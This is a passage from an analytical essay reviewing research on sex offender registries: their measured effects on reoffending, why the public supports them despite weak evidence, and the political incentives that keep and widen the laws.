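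Comparisons of people released before and after a law tend to err the other way, because sexual reoffending was falling anyway. In Michigan, 4.9% of people released between 1995 and 1999 had a new sex crime conviction within five years, compared with 2.9% of those released between 2010 and 2014. Both groups were on the registry. But a study that treated the first group as "before" and the second as "after" some new law would find an odds ratio of 0.58, a bigger apparent benefit than any in the table above.

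Part of that drop may be an artefact. Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott, who calculated the Michigan rates, point out that people who reoffend are more likely to still be on the registry years later, which makes reoffending rates in the early groups look higher. But they note that sexual reoffending has also fallen in Canada, which never had a public registry like the American ones, and that it fell in American states before their laws began.

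WSIPP's *Sex offender registration and community notification*, a second meta-analysis, gives some idea of how much this matters. It covers research up to 2016 and uses ten sources, none of them among the five above. Its pooled effect on crime is an increase of 0.016 on a standardised scale, with a standard error of 0.046. This converts to an odds ratio of about 1.03, with an interval from roughly 12% lower odds to 20% higher. Many of the underlying studies are the same ones that Zgoba and Mitchell used, so this isn't independent confirmation. But WSIPP's analysts look for credible evaluations and have historically adjusted for weak methods, and their estimate is very close to zero. I think much of the 20% in the raw averages comes from falling crime, though nobody has separated that from the effect of the laws.

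WSIPP also put the cost of registration at about $430 per person and estimated a 30% chance that the benefits exceed the costs. The calculation includes only effects on people already registered, because WSIPP had no way to value the deterrence of others.

### How many people a study needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

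$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the reoffending rates without and with the law. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 to 80% power. Suppose registration cuts reoffending from 5% to 4%, so that it prevents one repeat offence in five. Then

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.0384)}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}700$$

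A researcher would need about 6,700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the reduction. With 500 in each group, the chance is about 12%.

Eight of the 18 samples in the meta-analysis had fewer than 600 people each. A study with 275 people in each group can reliably detect a fall from 5% to about 1%, but not a much smaller one. Nobody expects registration to work that well, so a null result from a study of this size is nearly uninformative.

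In a small study, an estimated effect has to be very large to reach statistical significance, so if the true effect is modest, a significant estimate exaggerates it. This is another reason to be careful with Minnesota's threefold difference, besides the way Duwe and Donnay formed the groups.

Longer follow-up helps because more people have time to reoffend. If 10% reoffend without the law and 8% with it, the number needed in each group falls to about 3,200. But that follow-up takes a decade or two, during which supervision, sentencing and policing also change.

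Zgoba and Mitchell suggest that pooling studies eases the problem of low base rates. It does when the studies are similar, but these studies differ so much that the pooled interval is wider than the intervals of several individual studies.

### Why a registry can do little about total sex crime

Sandler, Freeman and Socia, in *Does a Watched Pot Boil?*, measured how much of New York's sex crime is reoffending by people the state could have registered. They examined every arrest in the state for a registrable sex offence from 1986 to 2006, ten years before the registry opened and eleven after. Of about 641 arrests a month, about 26, or 4.1%, were of people with an earlier conviction for a registrable sex offence.

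The other 96% had no earlier conviction of this kind, but some had offended before without being caught, and some had earlier arrests that did not lead to a conviction. Of the 169,051 people arrested over the period, only 41% were ever convicted of a registrable offence. People often summarise the finding as "95% of sex crimes are committed by first-time offenders", which overstates it. The point about registries still holds, because a state can register only the people it convicts.

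Preventing reoffending in New York could therefore have cut sex crime arrests by about 4% at most. A registry that prevented a fifth of repeat offences, which is more realistic, would have prevented about five of the 641 arrests a month. The monthly total typically varied by almost a hundred, so no one could see such a change in the statewide figures.

Sandler and colleagues therefore looked at repeat offenders separately, using a method that allows for seasonal patterns and longer trends. They found that arrests fell by only 0.14 a month after the law. The margin of error, calculated here from their test statistic, is five or six arrests either way, about a fifth of the monthly average of 26. So the New York data rule out a large effect on reoffending, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

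The 4% limit doesn't apply to deterrence of first offences. But arrests of people without an earlier conviction rose slightly after New York's law, by about 10 a month, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 8%. This result fits poorly with the reductions of 11% to 13% that researchers attributed to deterrence in South Carolina and in the 15 states Prescott and Rockoff studied.

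One result went in the other direction. Arrests for child molestation fell by 10 a month from an average of 42, just short of statistical significance, and nearly all of the fall was among people with no earlier conviction. Deterrence could explain this, but so could the national decline in child sexual abuse, or chance, given that Sandler and colleagues tested 17 series.

### Crimes that never reach the records

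Socia points out that if registration helps police catch people, as intended, registered people should be over-represented in the arrest figures that most of these studies use.

A law could prevent sex offences without lowering the recorded rate if it also made arrests more likely. Suppose a group would commit 100 sex offences without the law, and 12 would lead to an arrest. If the law prevents 20 of these offences and raises the arrest rate from 12% to 15%, the remaining 80 also lead to 12 arrests, so the recorded rate doesn't change.

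Little evidence supports a detection effect of this size. Prescott and Rockoff found none in their arrest data. Socia cites a study in which police with a registry made arrests for sex crimes by strangers just over a day faster, possibly because they could rule out registered people sooner.

Under-reporting could produce the opposite error, making the law look more effective than it is. Publishing an offender's name can identify the victim, especially when the victim is the offender's child, and Sandler and colleagues mention the concern that some victims stay silent for that reason. Recorded crime would then fall even if actual crime did not. No one has a good estimate of either bias, so we can't assume they cancel out.

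### Who is on Michigan's registry

Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott asked how much reoffending is left for the registry to reduce, rather than whether the registry reduces it. Their data came from the Michigan lawsuit, in which a court ordered the state police to hand over records on all 45,145 people subject to registration in January 2023. About 35,000 of them were living in the community. All three researchers were expert witnesses for the people suing the state and acknowledge that this may have influenced their analysis.

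They counted new convictions for sex crimes and subtracted time spent in prison. The reconviction rate was 3% to 5% after five years, 6% to 7% after ten, 9% after fifteen and 10% after twenty. These figures are lower than arrest figures would be and miss some crimes in other states. The yearly risk was highest just after release and then fell. Between the fifth and tenth years it was roughly half what it had been in the first five.

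Most people on the registry are well past the years when they are most likely to reoffend. Of those living in the community, 63% had gone at least ten years without a new sex offence, and 31% at least twenty.

To estimate how many of Michigan's registrants now pose very little risk, the researchers started with risk at release. They assumed that registrants had the usual spread of scores on the Static-99R, a ten-item checklist based mainly on age and criminal record. The scores they did have, for 4,653 people who had been in prison, were only slightly higher than usual. They then lowered each group's risk for the time it had gone without a new sex offence, since risk roughly halves every five years. Finally, they allowed for convictions for other crimes, which keep the risk higher. They had poor data on those, so they did the calculation twice, first assuming that nobody had such a conviction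 and then that everybody did.

They compared the results with the chance that a man in the general population will ever be convicted of a sex offence, which is about 2%. Depending on the risk model, between 47% and 57% of the registered people in the community were at or below that level. Even under the pessimistic assumption, this group includes more than 16,000 people.

Michigan's tiers do not identify the people at above-average risk. The state assigns tiers by offence, and 70% of registrants living in the community are in Tier III, which means registration for life. Among people with a Static-99R score, 28% of those in Tier III had an above-average risk, compared with 63% of those in Tier I, the lowest tier.

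This helps to explain why the average effect is so hard to find. About half of the people on a registry like Michigan's have almost no reoffending to prevent, so the average effect could be close to zero even if registration restrained a dangerous minority. This is only a possibility, because the Michigan researchers did not test whether the registry changes anyone's behaviour.

### Which claims stand

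The claim that nobody has demonstrated a benefit from broad public registries holds up. The corrected averages suggest a possible benefit, but they come from raw comparisons made while crime was falling, and WSIPP's estimate is about zero. The most careful individual comparisons, such as the one in North Carolina, found no benefit either.

The evidence does not establish that the laws have no effect. With the five unsuitable studies removed, the interval for sexual reoffending still includes a reduction of more than a third, and even WSIPP's much narrower interval includes a reduction of about a tenth. The evidence also does not establish critics' claim that registries increase reoffending, although the same intervals include increases too small to detect.

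However, supporters can't claim that the laws have a large undetected effect on total sex crime through reoffending. Such an effect could be at most about 4% of arrests in New York and, by Socia's figures, no more than 10% elsewhere.

To narrow the range, researchers need groups that are both large and similar, and so far they have had only one or the other. The large studies in Washington State and across 15 states compared groups that were not alike, and North Carolina's two very similar groups totaled only 2,005 people. The removals from Michigan's registry in 2026 may make a better comparison possible.

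## Why public support survives the evidence

Few supporters of registries know the research, which may explain some of their support. When psychologists tell people about it, support drops, sometimes by a lot, but most people stay in favour. They must either value something about the laws besides their effect on reoffending or discount what researchers tell them, and there is evidence for both.

### What people say in surveys

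In 2005 Gallup found that 94% of Americans favoured registration for people convicted of child molestation and 5% opposed it. Only a third were very or somewhat concerned that registration would lead to harassment. In a YouGov poll, 62% thought it very important that the information is public, and 66% of parents had checked the register, compared with 46% of adults without children under 18. The *National Crime Poll* (2025) by the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, reports overwhelming support for electronic tracking of registered people with no fixed address, but support for tracking is weak evidence of support for the registry itself.

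*Shooting the Messenger* (2023), an article on how the public judges experts, collects other studies that asked whether support depends on evidence at all. *Public Perceptions About Sex Offenders and Community Protection Policies* (Levenson, Brannon and colleagues, 2007) surveyed a convenience sample in Florida, and 73% at least partly agreed that they would support these policies without scientific evidence that they reduce sexual abuse. In a later Ohio sample, 51% said the same. Socia and Harris (2016) surveyed a representative online panel, and 58% said research findings would not change their view of registration and notification.

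These answers may overstate how fixed opinion is. Agreeing with a hypothetical statement has no consequences for the respondent. *The Influence of Victim Type on the Public's Perceptions of SORN* points out that the surveys usually ask about "sex offenders" as if they were all alike. A respondent picturing a child murderer may feel differently about the many registrants who pose little risk.

### Crime control theater and AMBER Alerts

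In 2008 Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller coined the term *crime control theater* for responses to crime that produce "the appearance, but not the fact, of crime control". They adapted it from "security theater", Bruce Schneier's name for visible security measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Yelderman, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Crime Control Theater*, give four criteria for such a policy:

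- Legislators enact it in haste during a *moral panic*, a wave of fear out of proportion to the danger.
- Officials promote it and the public accepts it almost without question.
- It fits a familiar story about the crime, such as the stranger who preys on an innocent child.
- It fails to do what it promised, and may cause harm that nobody intended.

Griffin and Miller's original case was the AMBER Alert system, which asks the public to look out for an abducted child. Texas created the first version after the abduction and murder of Amber Hagerman in 1996, and Congress made the system national in 2003. When a child goes missing, the police issue an alert if they judge that there is enough evidence of danger and enough usable information. They then describe the child, the suspect and the car on television, road signs and mobile phones.

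About three-quarters of abducted children who are murdered die within three hours, according to Pacific Standard. But the police need time to check that a case meets the criteria for an Amber Alert, and they know least at the start. Griffin calls this an inherent contradiction in *Amber Alerts, are they as effective as portrayed?* (2020), an article in the student newspaper The Baylor Lariat. The article reports his finding that the police issued the alert within three hours in fewer than 37% of cases. Even when they do, a stranger has to see the alert, recognise the car and call in time.

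The Justice Department's *AMBER Alert* page reports that alerts had led to the recovery of 1,312 children by the end of 2025, but a recovered child was not necessarily in mortal danger. Griffin (2010), in *Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes*, examined 333 celebrated successes and found that they rarely involved a clear threat to life. Griffin, Williams and Kadleck (2022), in *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, used media accounts to code 472 alerts from 2012 to 2015. If alerts were saving children from killers, one would expect the successes to look more dangerous than the cases in which the child came home safely without the alert's help. The two groups looked alike on everything the researchers could measure. The abductor's relationship to the child best predicted whether the child came home safely.

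Most abductors in AMBER Alert cases are relatives. Of 170 cases in 2024, fathers accounted for nearly 33% and mothers for nearly 27%, while strangers accounted for 5%, according to the IAED Journal's *AMBER Alert Program Turns 30*. A defender of the system quoted by NBC Connecticut says that researchers have the benefit of hindsight, while the police must decide with the information they have at the time. That is a good defence of the officers, but it doesn't show that alerts save lives.

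A better defence is that recovering a child from a parent who had no right to take them is worth something, and that alerts could save a few lives even if no one can prove it. Five per cent of 170 is eight or nine children a year, far too few for a statistical test. So the evidence shows that alerts rarely do what their promoters advertise, but not that they do nothing.

Registries raise the same problem. They easily meet the first three criteria, but the research cannot establish "empirical failure" because it does not rule out a modest benefit.

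### Do people support these laws unusually blindly?

If crime control theater is a special kind of law, people should be unusually willing to support it without believing that it works. *The Public's Perception of Crime Control Theater Laws* (Krauss, Cook and colleagues, 2019) tested this by asking 540 Americans to rate ten laws from 0 to 10, first for effectiveness and then for how much they supported each one. Five were supposed examples of theater and five were ordinary laws. The table shows seven of the ten.

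| Law | Support | Perceived effectiveness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER Alerts | 8.95 | 7.79 | 1.16 |
| Sex offender registries | 8.74 | 6.92 | 1.82 |
| Sex offender housing restrictions | 8.63 | 6.63 | 2.00 |
| Three-strikes sentencing | 6.38 | 5.68 | 0.70 |
| Speed limits | 8.89 | 7.81 | 1.08 |
| Seat belt laws | 8.11 | 6.40 | 1.71 |
| Voter registration | 7.83 | 5.97 | 1.86 |

On average, support exceeded perceived effectiveness by 1.41 points for the theater laws and 1.16 for the ordinary ones. Krauss and colleagues suggest that people may be emotionally attached to the theater laws, but I doubt these ratings show much attachment. The difference for registries is about the same as for seat belt laws and voter registration, so people seem to support most laws more strongly than they believe the laws work.

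Respondents were plainly mistaken in rating registries as more effective than seat belt laws, for which the evidence is far stronger. But the survey described registries as restricting what sex offenders may do and never mentioned publishing their names, so some respondents may have rated a different law from the one they live under. The sample was also 68% women, who support these laws more than men do.

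Three-strikes laws, which impose very long sentences for a third offence, are an encouraging exception. They drew much less support than the other laws, and liberals rated them 4.85 while conservatives rated them 7.50. Krauss and colleagues suggest that the public may have learned about overcrowded prisons and racial disparities. A popular law can therefore lose support, though three-strikes laws were also opposed by one political side, and registries are not.

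### What happens when people read the evidence

Koon-Magnin (2015), in *Perceptions of and support for sex offender policies*, tested the Florida finding in an experiment with two samples of Alabama residents. Randomly chosen participants read a one-line disclaimer that no scientific evidence shows the policies reduce sexual abuse. They supported the policies as much as participants who had not read it, but such a short disclaimer is easy to ignore.

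*Must the Show Go On?* (Campbell and Newheiser, 2019) reports three studies with 298, 147 and 552 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants read about sex offender registration laws and residence restrictions, which ban registered people from living near places such as schools. They rated their support for the laws, their confidence in that opinion and how well they thought the laws worked. Then they read evidence that the laws fail to reduce sex crimes, and gave the same ratings again.

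Average support fell by 0.69 standard deviations (*d* = −0.69). A standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are, and by convention a difference of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Afterwards, average support was still above the midpoint of the scale, by *d* = 0.46. If both figures use roughly the same standard deviation, support started about 1.15 above the midpoint and the evidence removed about 60% of that. Later papers have both understated and overstated the drop. Krauss and colleagues call the effect small, while *Shooting the Messenger* says that people ended up neutral. It would be fairer to say that the evidence reduced average support from strong to mild.

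Campbell and Newheiser then tried to explain the support that remained. In the first study, some participants rated laws aimed at white-collar criminals rather than sex offenders. The pattern was the same, which suggests that disgust at sex offenders is not the whole explanation. In the other two studies, they asked people why they supported the laws and matched the evidence to those reasons, but this also made little difference. People rated the evidence as strong and credible, so they had not dismissed it. About 56% agreed that they would favour the laws even without any evidence that the laws stop sex crime.

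So people can accept the evidence and still favour the law. According to the study's public summary, they stayed positive even right after learning that the laws also harm offenders and the public. This isn't necessarily irrational. Participants read that the laws do not work, but the research doesn't go that far, so someone could still suspect a small benefit and think it worth the harm without contradicting the evidence. The participants were mostly white, with a mean age of about 35, and the study measured their opinions only minutes after the reading, so it doesn't show how years of public argument would affect support.

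Krauss, Cook and colleagues, in *Changing the Public's Crime Control Theater Attitudes*, showed people five-minute videos about the unintended harms of the laws. Some watched a narrated slideshow and others watched a news story, such as one about a young mother on the sex offender registry because she had sex with a 14-year-old when she was 19. Among 217 people, average support fell from 8.53 to 7.48 out of 10, while perceived effectiveness hardly changed (6.60 to 6.54). Viewers found the stories more engaging and emotional than the slideshows, but the stories were no more persuasive. This counts against the idea that only emotional appeals can change emotional attitudes.

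In a second experiment, with 133 people, Krauss and colleagues asked again a week later. Support for registries, which had started at about 9.2, was still down at about 7.3, but belief in their effectiveness, which had dipped right after the videos, had almost returned to its starting level. People seem to have kept believing that registries do harm but stopped believing that they don't work. The groups were small, and the researchers had removed 63 people who failed a check on what they had watched. Some viewers may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Even so, most still clearly supported the laws a week after hearing about the harms.

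Outside a laboratory, people usually hear evidence from an expert whose motives they can question. In *Shooting the Messenger*, a professor or a police chief told about 1,000 Americans that harsher punishment makes offenders more likely to reoffend and that treatment works better. People rated the speaker 0.31 standard deviations less credible when the claim was about sex offenders instead of drunk drivers. They also rated the professor 0.25 standard deviations less credible than the police chief for identical testimony.

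The article also reports that the damage to the expert's credibility carries over to later claims, here about mental health care in prisons, but the evidence for this is less convincing. Lower credibility did predict slightly less belief in the later claim, but people who had heard the expert on sex offenders did not believe that claim less overall. The experiment was also about treatment, not registries. It does show that an expert who recommends leniency for sex offenders loses credibility, and that a police officer making the same case would be received more favorably.

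### Vivid crimes and small risks

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Walker Wilson (2013) notes in *The Expansion of Criminal Registries and the Illusion of Control* that states tend to create registries for sensational, heavily reported crimes.

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this habit can spread through a whole society, in what they called an *availability cascade*. News of a shocking case makes people worry and talk about it. Others have no information of their own, so they take their neighbours' worry as evidence that the danger is common. Those who doubt it keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Because the public is now interested, reporters and campaigners supply more cases, and each one makes the danger easier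 to imagine.

After a neighbour murdered Megan Kanka, anyone in New Jersey who pointed out that such murders are very rare would have seemed indifferent to a dead child. A cascade would explain why states legislated so quickly and with so little opposition while sex crime was falling. It explains thirty years of support less well, unless new cases keep reviving the fear. It is also hard to test afterwards, because nobody recorded who was privately sceptical.

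Not all of the public's beliefs are exaggerated. Gallup found that 66% of Americans thought it likely that someone convicted of child molestation lived in their neighbourhood. About 29 of every 10,000 residents are now on sex offender registries, so a neighbourhood of 1,000 people has about three on average, though not all of them offended against children. People are more likely to misjudge how much danger those neighbours pose.

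Sunstein's other idea, *probability neglect*, is that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and hardly about how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%.

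Jurors seem to reason in a similar way about sex offenders. Knighton and colleagues (2014) surveyed people who had served on Texas juries in civil commitment cases. About 54% considered a 1% chance of reoffending enough to commit someone after a prison sentence. At that threshold, a state would commit 100 people to stop one from reoffending. But a juror who considered the numbers and decided that one rape outweighs the liberty of 99 people would give the same answer, so the survey can't distinguish neglect of probability from an extreme view about whose interests count.

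If people do neglect probability, that helps explain why learning that registries barely reduce an already small risk does so little to change their minds. A parent who pictures the worst case wants to have done something about it, however unlikely it is.

Walker Wilson thinks registries appeal to people mainly because they give a sense of control. People fear risks more when they can't control them, and they look for information about a threat even when it is unlikely to change the outcome. A registry gives them something to look up. This fits the large share of parents who have checked one, and the move by states to create or propose registries for new crimes (methamphetamine production, domestic violence and animal abuse). But parents may also check because they expect to use what they find, and we can't tell their reason from the checking alone.

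Yelderman and colleagues found a further motive, guilt. Among people who doubted that a policy worked, the supporters were those who expected to feel guilty, presumably if they opposed it and a child came to harm. This link was stronger among women. People who believed that the policy worked supported it whether or not they expected guilt. The finding is a correlation among students and online workers, but it describes supporters whom evidence against the policy would not sway, because they already doubt that it works.

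### Punishment, a right to know and reassurance

All of these explanations treat public support as a mistake. But laws often have several purposes, and someone who supports a registry for a reason other than reducing reoffending isn't making a mistake about reoffending.

Krauss and colleagues suggest that some people may support these laws only because they want to punish sex offenders. A study of reoffending has no bearing on whether someone deserves to be on a public list. But punishment has to be in proportion to the crime, and listing someone for life because of the category of their conviction is a crude way to achieve that. Legislators also presented these laws as protection, and might have had to defend them differently if they had called them punishment.

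Others believe they have a right to know who lives nearby and, as NCMEC notes, that the information reduces fear and helps people plan. This right doesn't depend on crime rates, just as a patient may want a diagnosis even if it won't change the treatment. The objection is that the registry is misleading, because it shows a name and an offence, and in a state like Michigan the legal tier is a poor guide to the person's actual risk.

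The third reason is reassurance. The law review article *Punishment as Placebo* argues that criminal policy can be valuable both for making people safer and for making them feel safer. Harsh punishment might relieve fear of crime without reducing crime, just as a placebo may make patients feel better without treating their illness. The article is about mass imprisonment, but the argument applies at least as well to registries. Fear of crime is unpleasant and can keep people from letting their children play outside, so a policy that relieved it would do some good.

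The low cost makes this argument stronger than critics tend to admit. WSIPP estimates that registration costs about $430 per registrant. For the 972,000 people now on the lists, that comes to about $420 million, or less than $2 per American adult. Many people would probably pay that for some peace of mind.

But the policy has to reassure people, and it isn't clear that registries do. *Punishment as Placebo* itself cites a study by Corradi and Baumer that found higher levels of imprisonment did not reduce fear of crime. A map with a dozen marked houses could easily frighten a parent more than no map. None of the surveys above measured whether people feel safer after checking the registry.

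When registries reassure people, the reassurance may be false. A parent who finds no registered person on the street may relax about a coach, a cousin or a family friend, though people with no previous conviction commit most sex crimes. A medical placebo seldom endangers a patient unless it replaces a treatment that works. Critics say that theater in public policy does similar harm by using up money and attention that could go to effective measures. This is plausible, but it assumes that a better programme exists and that legislators would have funded it, and nobody has shown that they would.

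The most serious objection to registries is the harm they do to registered people. The R Street Institute's *Rethinking sex-offender registries* describes people who need permission to move house and often to travel, and who in some states must carry a specially marked driver's licence. Many can't live near a school or day-care centre, so their partners and children have to move with them or live apart. In the Florida case that Krauss and colleagues used in one of their videos, men who had served their sentences were living under a road bridge without proper sanitation.

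People who take a placebo bear its side effects themselves, but with registries the public gets whatever reassurance there is, while registered people and their families suffer most of the harm. That could be justified for the minority of registrants who are dangerous, but it is much harder to justify for the roughly half whose risk is no higher than that of other men. *Punishment as Placebo* rejects placebo punishments for similar reasons. The video experiments suggest that the public could be open to this objection, since hearing about the harm lowered people's support for the laws for longer than it lowered their belief that the laws work.

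## Why legislatures and agencies keep and widen the laws

Voters might accept a narrower registry, but legislators have seldom tested this. They worry less about average opinion than about a single crime that someone they removed from the registry might commit.

### Blame for the next crime

A small model shows the problem. Suppose a legislator backs a bill to remove people from the registry only if

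$$C > p \times B$$

where $C$ is the credit the legislator expects for the bill, $p$ is the chance that a removed person commits a crime that makes the news before the next election, and $B$ is the blame that would follow. Nobody has measured these quantities, but rough numbers are enough to see how the decision goes.

If a bill removes 20,000 people from a sex offender registry, and each has a 0.1% chance of committing a new sex offence in a given year, they would together commit about 20 new offences a year. This is a low-risk group. Each person's risk over twenty years is about 2%, close to the lifetime figure for men in general, and Michigan alone has more than 16,000 registered people at or below that level. But if one in twenty of the new offences becomes a big news story, the chance of at least one such story in a two-year term is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If only one in a hundred does,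 the chance is still 33%.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the registry works. If the registry never prevented an offence, the same 20 would have happened without the bill. But nobody can prove that a particular crime would have happened anyway, and a reporter can truthfully write that the culprit was on the registry until the legislature took him off. When a man who is still registered reoffends, a legislator who left the law alone is in a much safer position and can propose a stricter one.

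There is little credit to offset this. At WSIPP's estimate of $430 per registrant, the bill would save about $8.6 million, or about a dollar per adult in a state with eight million adults.

Politicians have said openly that they expect blame to work this way. *Megan's Laws as a Case Study in Political Stasis* (Logan, 2011) quotes a House debate from August 1994, when negotiators had left public notification out of the federal bill. Representative Jennifer Dunn warned them that "the next little girl killed by a released predator will haunt them". Notification was in the law a month later. The paper also quotes the criminologist Michael Tonry, who wrote that for a politician "leaving things as they are poses no electoral risks".

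Outsiders also publicly judge states on these laws. The advocacy group Parents for Megan's Law has graded states from A to F and gave New York a D in 2006. After the television host Bill O'Reilly listed Alabama among the states that did not seem to care about the issue, its legislature met in special session to consider tougher rules. In Georgia, the sheriffs' association wanted to change a rule that kept registered people away from school bus stops, because officers found it hard to enforce. One sheriff complained that anyone who failed to support the bill was "seen as soft on crime", according to *The Perils of Panicked Legislation* (Logan, 2025).

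All this shows that politicians threaten each other with blame and act to avoid it. It doesn't show that voters would punish a repeal, because too few legislators have attempted one to tell. Legislators may overestimate the danger, but fear of it is enough to stop them. The model also suggests that they might act when somebody else will take the blame. A court order shifts the blame in this way, as Michigan's legislators found.

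### Victims' names and sincere sponsors

The political scientist Murray Edelman offered a different explanation for laws that do little. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that a policy often reassures the general public while organised groups get the material benefits. Once reassured, people stop paying attention, and nobody checks whether the policy works.

Registries fit only part of Edelman's account. They were at least meant to reassure the public, but the public did not go quiet, and parents and advocacy groups kept demanding stricter laws for years. The Illinois Sex Offender Management Board fits better. It took on its duties in 2004, and one of its main tasks was to track sex offenders after prison. NPR Illinois reported that state auditors later found the board had built no tracking system and had no solid plan for one. It lacked staff and money, while 10,039 people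 were eligible for its monitoring. Even the legislator who complained about this began by saying "I'm as tough as anybody on these offenders".

Naming a symbolic law after a victim makes it harder to repeal and raises $B$ in the model above. Indiana has Zachary's Law, Texas has Ashley's Law, and the Adam Walsh Act opens with a list of seventeen victims. In the 1996 debate on the federal Megan's Law, one congressman said that "we must not allow this little girl's life to be taken in vain". Logan argues that opponents of such a bill risk looking hostile to a particular child as well as soft on crime, and that anyone who later tries to repeal it seems to attack the child's memory.

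Interviews suggest that legislators sincerely believed in these laws. Meloy, Curtis and Boatwright (2013), in *Sponsors of Sex Offender Bills Speak Up*, interviewed 61 state policymakers chosen because they had sponsored bills on sex offenders. Most said they had drafted their laws to make the public safer and believed the laws were working, though they had no data to show it. By Logan's account of the study, 60% thought the laws were effective but could not cite any supporting research. The policymakers also described many complications and possible harms of their own laws, but remained convinced that the laws were necessary. *Views from the Top and Bottom*, which adds interviews with 25 criminal justice practitioners, reports that both groups considered the laws effective, admitted serious problems with them, and said that particular victims' cases created the sense that more laws were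 needed.

Sample and Kadleck (2008), in *Sex Offender Laws*, asked Illinois officials how they had formed their views of sex offending in the 1990s. The officials said they relied on the media for events, trends and even crime statistics. Heavy coverage of a notorious case alarmed the public, officials responded with a bill, and the bill drew more coverage. So a legislator could sincerely believe in a law, and believe that the public wanted it, because of the same news reports.

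These interviews are the best direct evidence about motive, but they covered sponsors, the people most likely to believe in their own bills, and not colleagues who had doubts and voted yes anyway. Politicians also have little reason to admit to an interviewer that a child protection law was for show. Many legislators may well have privately doubted bills that passed unanimously.

States also don't always pass popular symbolic laws. *The Politics of Symbolic Laws*, a study of all fifty states' archives, points out that theories of expressive lawmaking can explain why some states passed residence restrictions but not why others declined to.

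### Federal money and the states that refuse it

Since 1994, Congress has pressed states to adopt these laws by threatening to cut their main federal crime-fighting grant, now called the Byrne grant, by 10%. The threat seemed to work at first. Every state had both kinds of law by 1999, but 38 already had registration when Congress acted, so the threat can explain only part of the spread. Logan expected the same pressure to succeed with the Adam Walsh Act.

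So far it hasn't. After extensions, states had until July 2011 to meet the new standard. Sixteen had met it by autumn 2012, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Still Resisting National Sex Offender Law* (2012). By early 2017, 18 had. The current federal list, the SMART Office's *Substantially Implemented*, still includes 18 states, along with 4 territories and 137 tribes.

The penalty is smaller than it sounds. According to the SMART Office's *Implementation Documents*, 60% of a state's Byrne allocation goes to the state government and 40% to local governments and tribes. The cut broadly applies only to the state government's part, so it is about 6% of the total. North Carolina expected to lose about $860,000 a year, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *SORNA General Information* (2011). Texas estimated that complying would cost $38 million or more and that the penalty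 would be $1.4 million. If both estimates were right and the cost of complying came only once, Texas could pay the penalty for 27 years before spending as much as it would have spent to comply.

Some states also objected to the standard itself. Nebraska's legislators opposed lifetime registration for juveniles. California used individual risk assessments to place people on its registry and said that the federal rules would leave it with "a less than robust" system. In 2012 Nebraska, California, Arizona, Arkansas and Texas neither complied nor asked for the withheld money back. The other 29 non-compliant states asked for it back, which a state can do if it spends the money on moving towards compliance.

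The shortfall doesn't contradict the blame model, because the 32 state governments that resisted a tougher law named after a murdered child still kept their registries. A Texas legislator who votes against the federal standard takes nobody off the list, and can say that Texas already has a strict law. The cost of complying was also large and visible in state budgets, unlike the cost of the original laws. States will therefore resist expansion when it is expensive and refusing it is politically safe. States that give up some federal money keep their registries anyway, so that money isn't what keeps the registries going.

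These states have not rejected most of what Congress wanted. *State Implementation of the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act*, a study of Justice Department records, found that many parts of the standard were in force in all or most states, and warned against judging the policy by the count of 18.

The SMART Office's *SORNA State and Territory Implementation Progress Check* (2025) assesses each state in five areas, including which offences it covers and how it shares information. The requirements for passing include offence-based tiers, email alerts when a registered person moves nearby, and 21 days' notice of foreign travel. Reviewers do not check whether fewer people reoffend. The list of compliant states includes South Carolina, where researchers found no reduction in reoffending, but not Minnesota or Washington, the two states with the most favourable evaluations.

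The law also supports a small administration of its own. A presidential appointee heads the SMART Office, one of six programme offices in the Justice Department's main grant-making agency. Congress gave the Adam Walsh grant programme $19 million for 2026, including $1 million for the national website. The department requests the same total for 2027, split into two budget lines, in its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2026). It also proposes ending a $50 million programme for preventing community violence and a $15 million programme for police body cameras. Registration may have powerful defenders in the budget process, or it may cost too little to be worth cutting.

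States that comply also have a small stake in the arrangement, because they get a bonus from the money withheld from other states. Logan expects registry agencies and the private companies that sell data and alerts about registered people to defend the status quo, but he documents no lobbying. Police have sometimes opposed the status quo. Besides the Georgia sheriffs, law enforcement associations in Iowa asked the legislature to change a law limiting where registered people could live, because of its harmful effects, but legislators refused.

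### How the registries grow

In the 2007–08 sessions, legislators in 44 states introduced 1,500 bills about sex offenders and passed 275 of them, according to figures that Lobanov-Rostovsky cites. Illinois widened its registration law over time. The 1986 law covered four offences and applied only from a second conviction. In 1995, after a man kidnapped and murdered a six-year-old girl, legislators voted unanimously and without debate to register people after a first offence and to include those with adult victims. Public notification began that year. At first it was optional for officials and covered only offences against children, but in 1999 notification on the internet became compulsory. By 2011, thirty crimes led to registration.

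States have at various times required sex offender registration for public urination, peeping and, in Alabama, posting an obscene bumper sticker. A Kansas court made a man register for a burglary in which he took women's underwear. These cases get attention because they are absurd, but they aren't typical. Of the more than 18,000 people on the Illinois registry in late 2003, 78% had convictions for criminal sexual assault or aggravated sexual abuse.

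Public panic explains the first laws better than the later changes. Logan reports that Robert Lytle reviewed state laws over time and found that many amendments were technical or procedural and got little publicity. The amendments' timing and content also varied between states, which one wouldn't expect if national panic were driving them.

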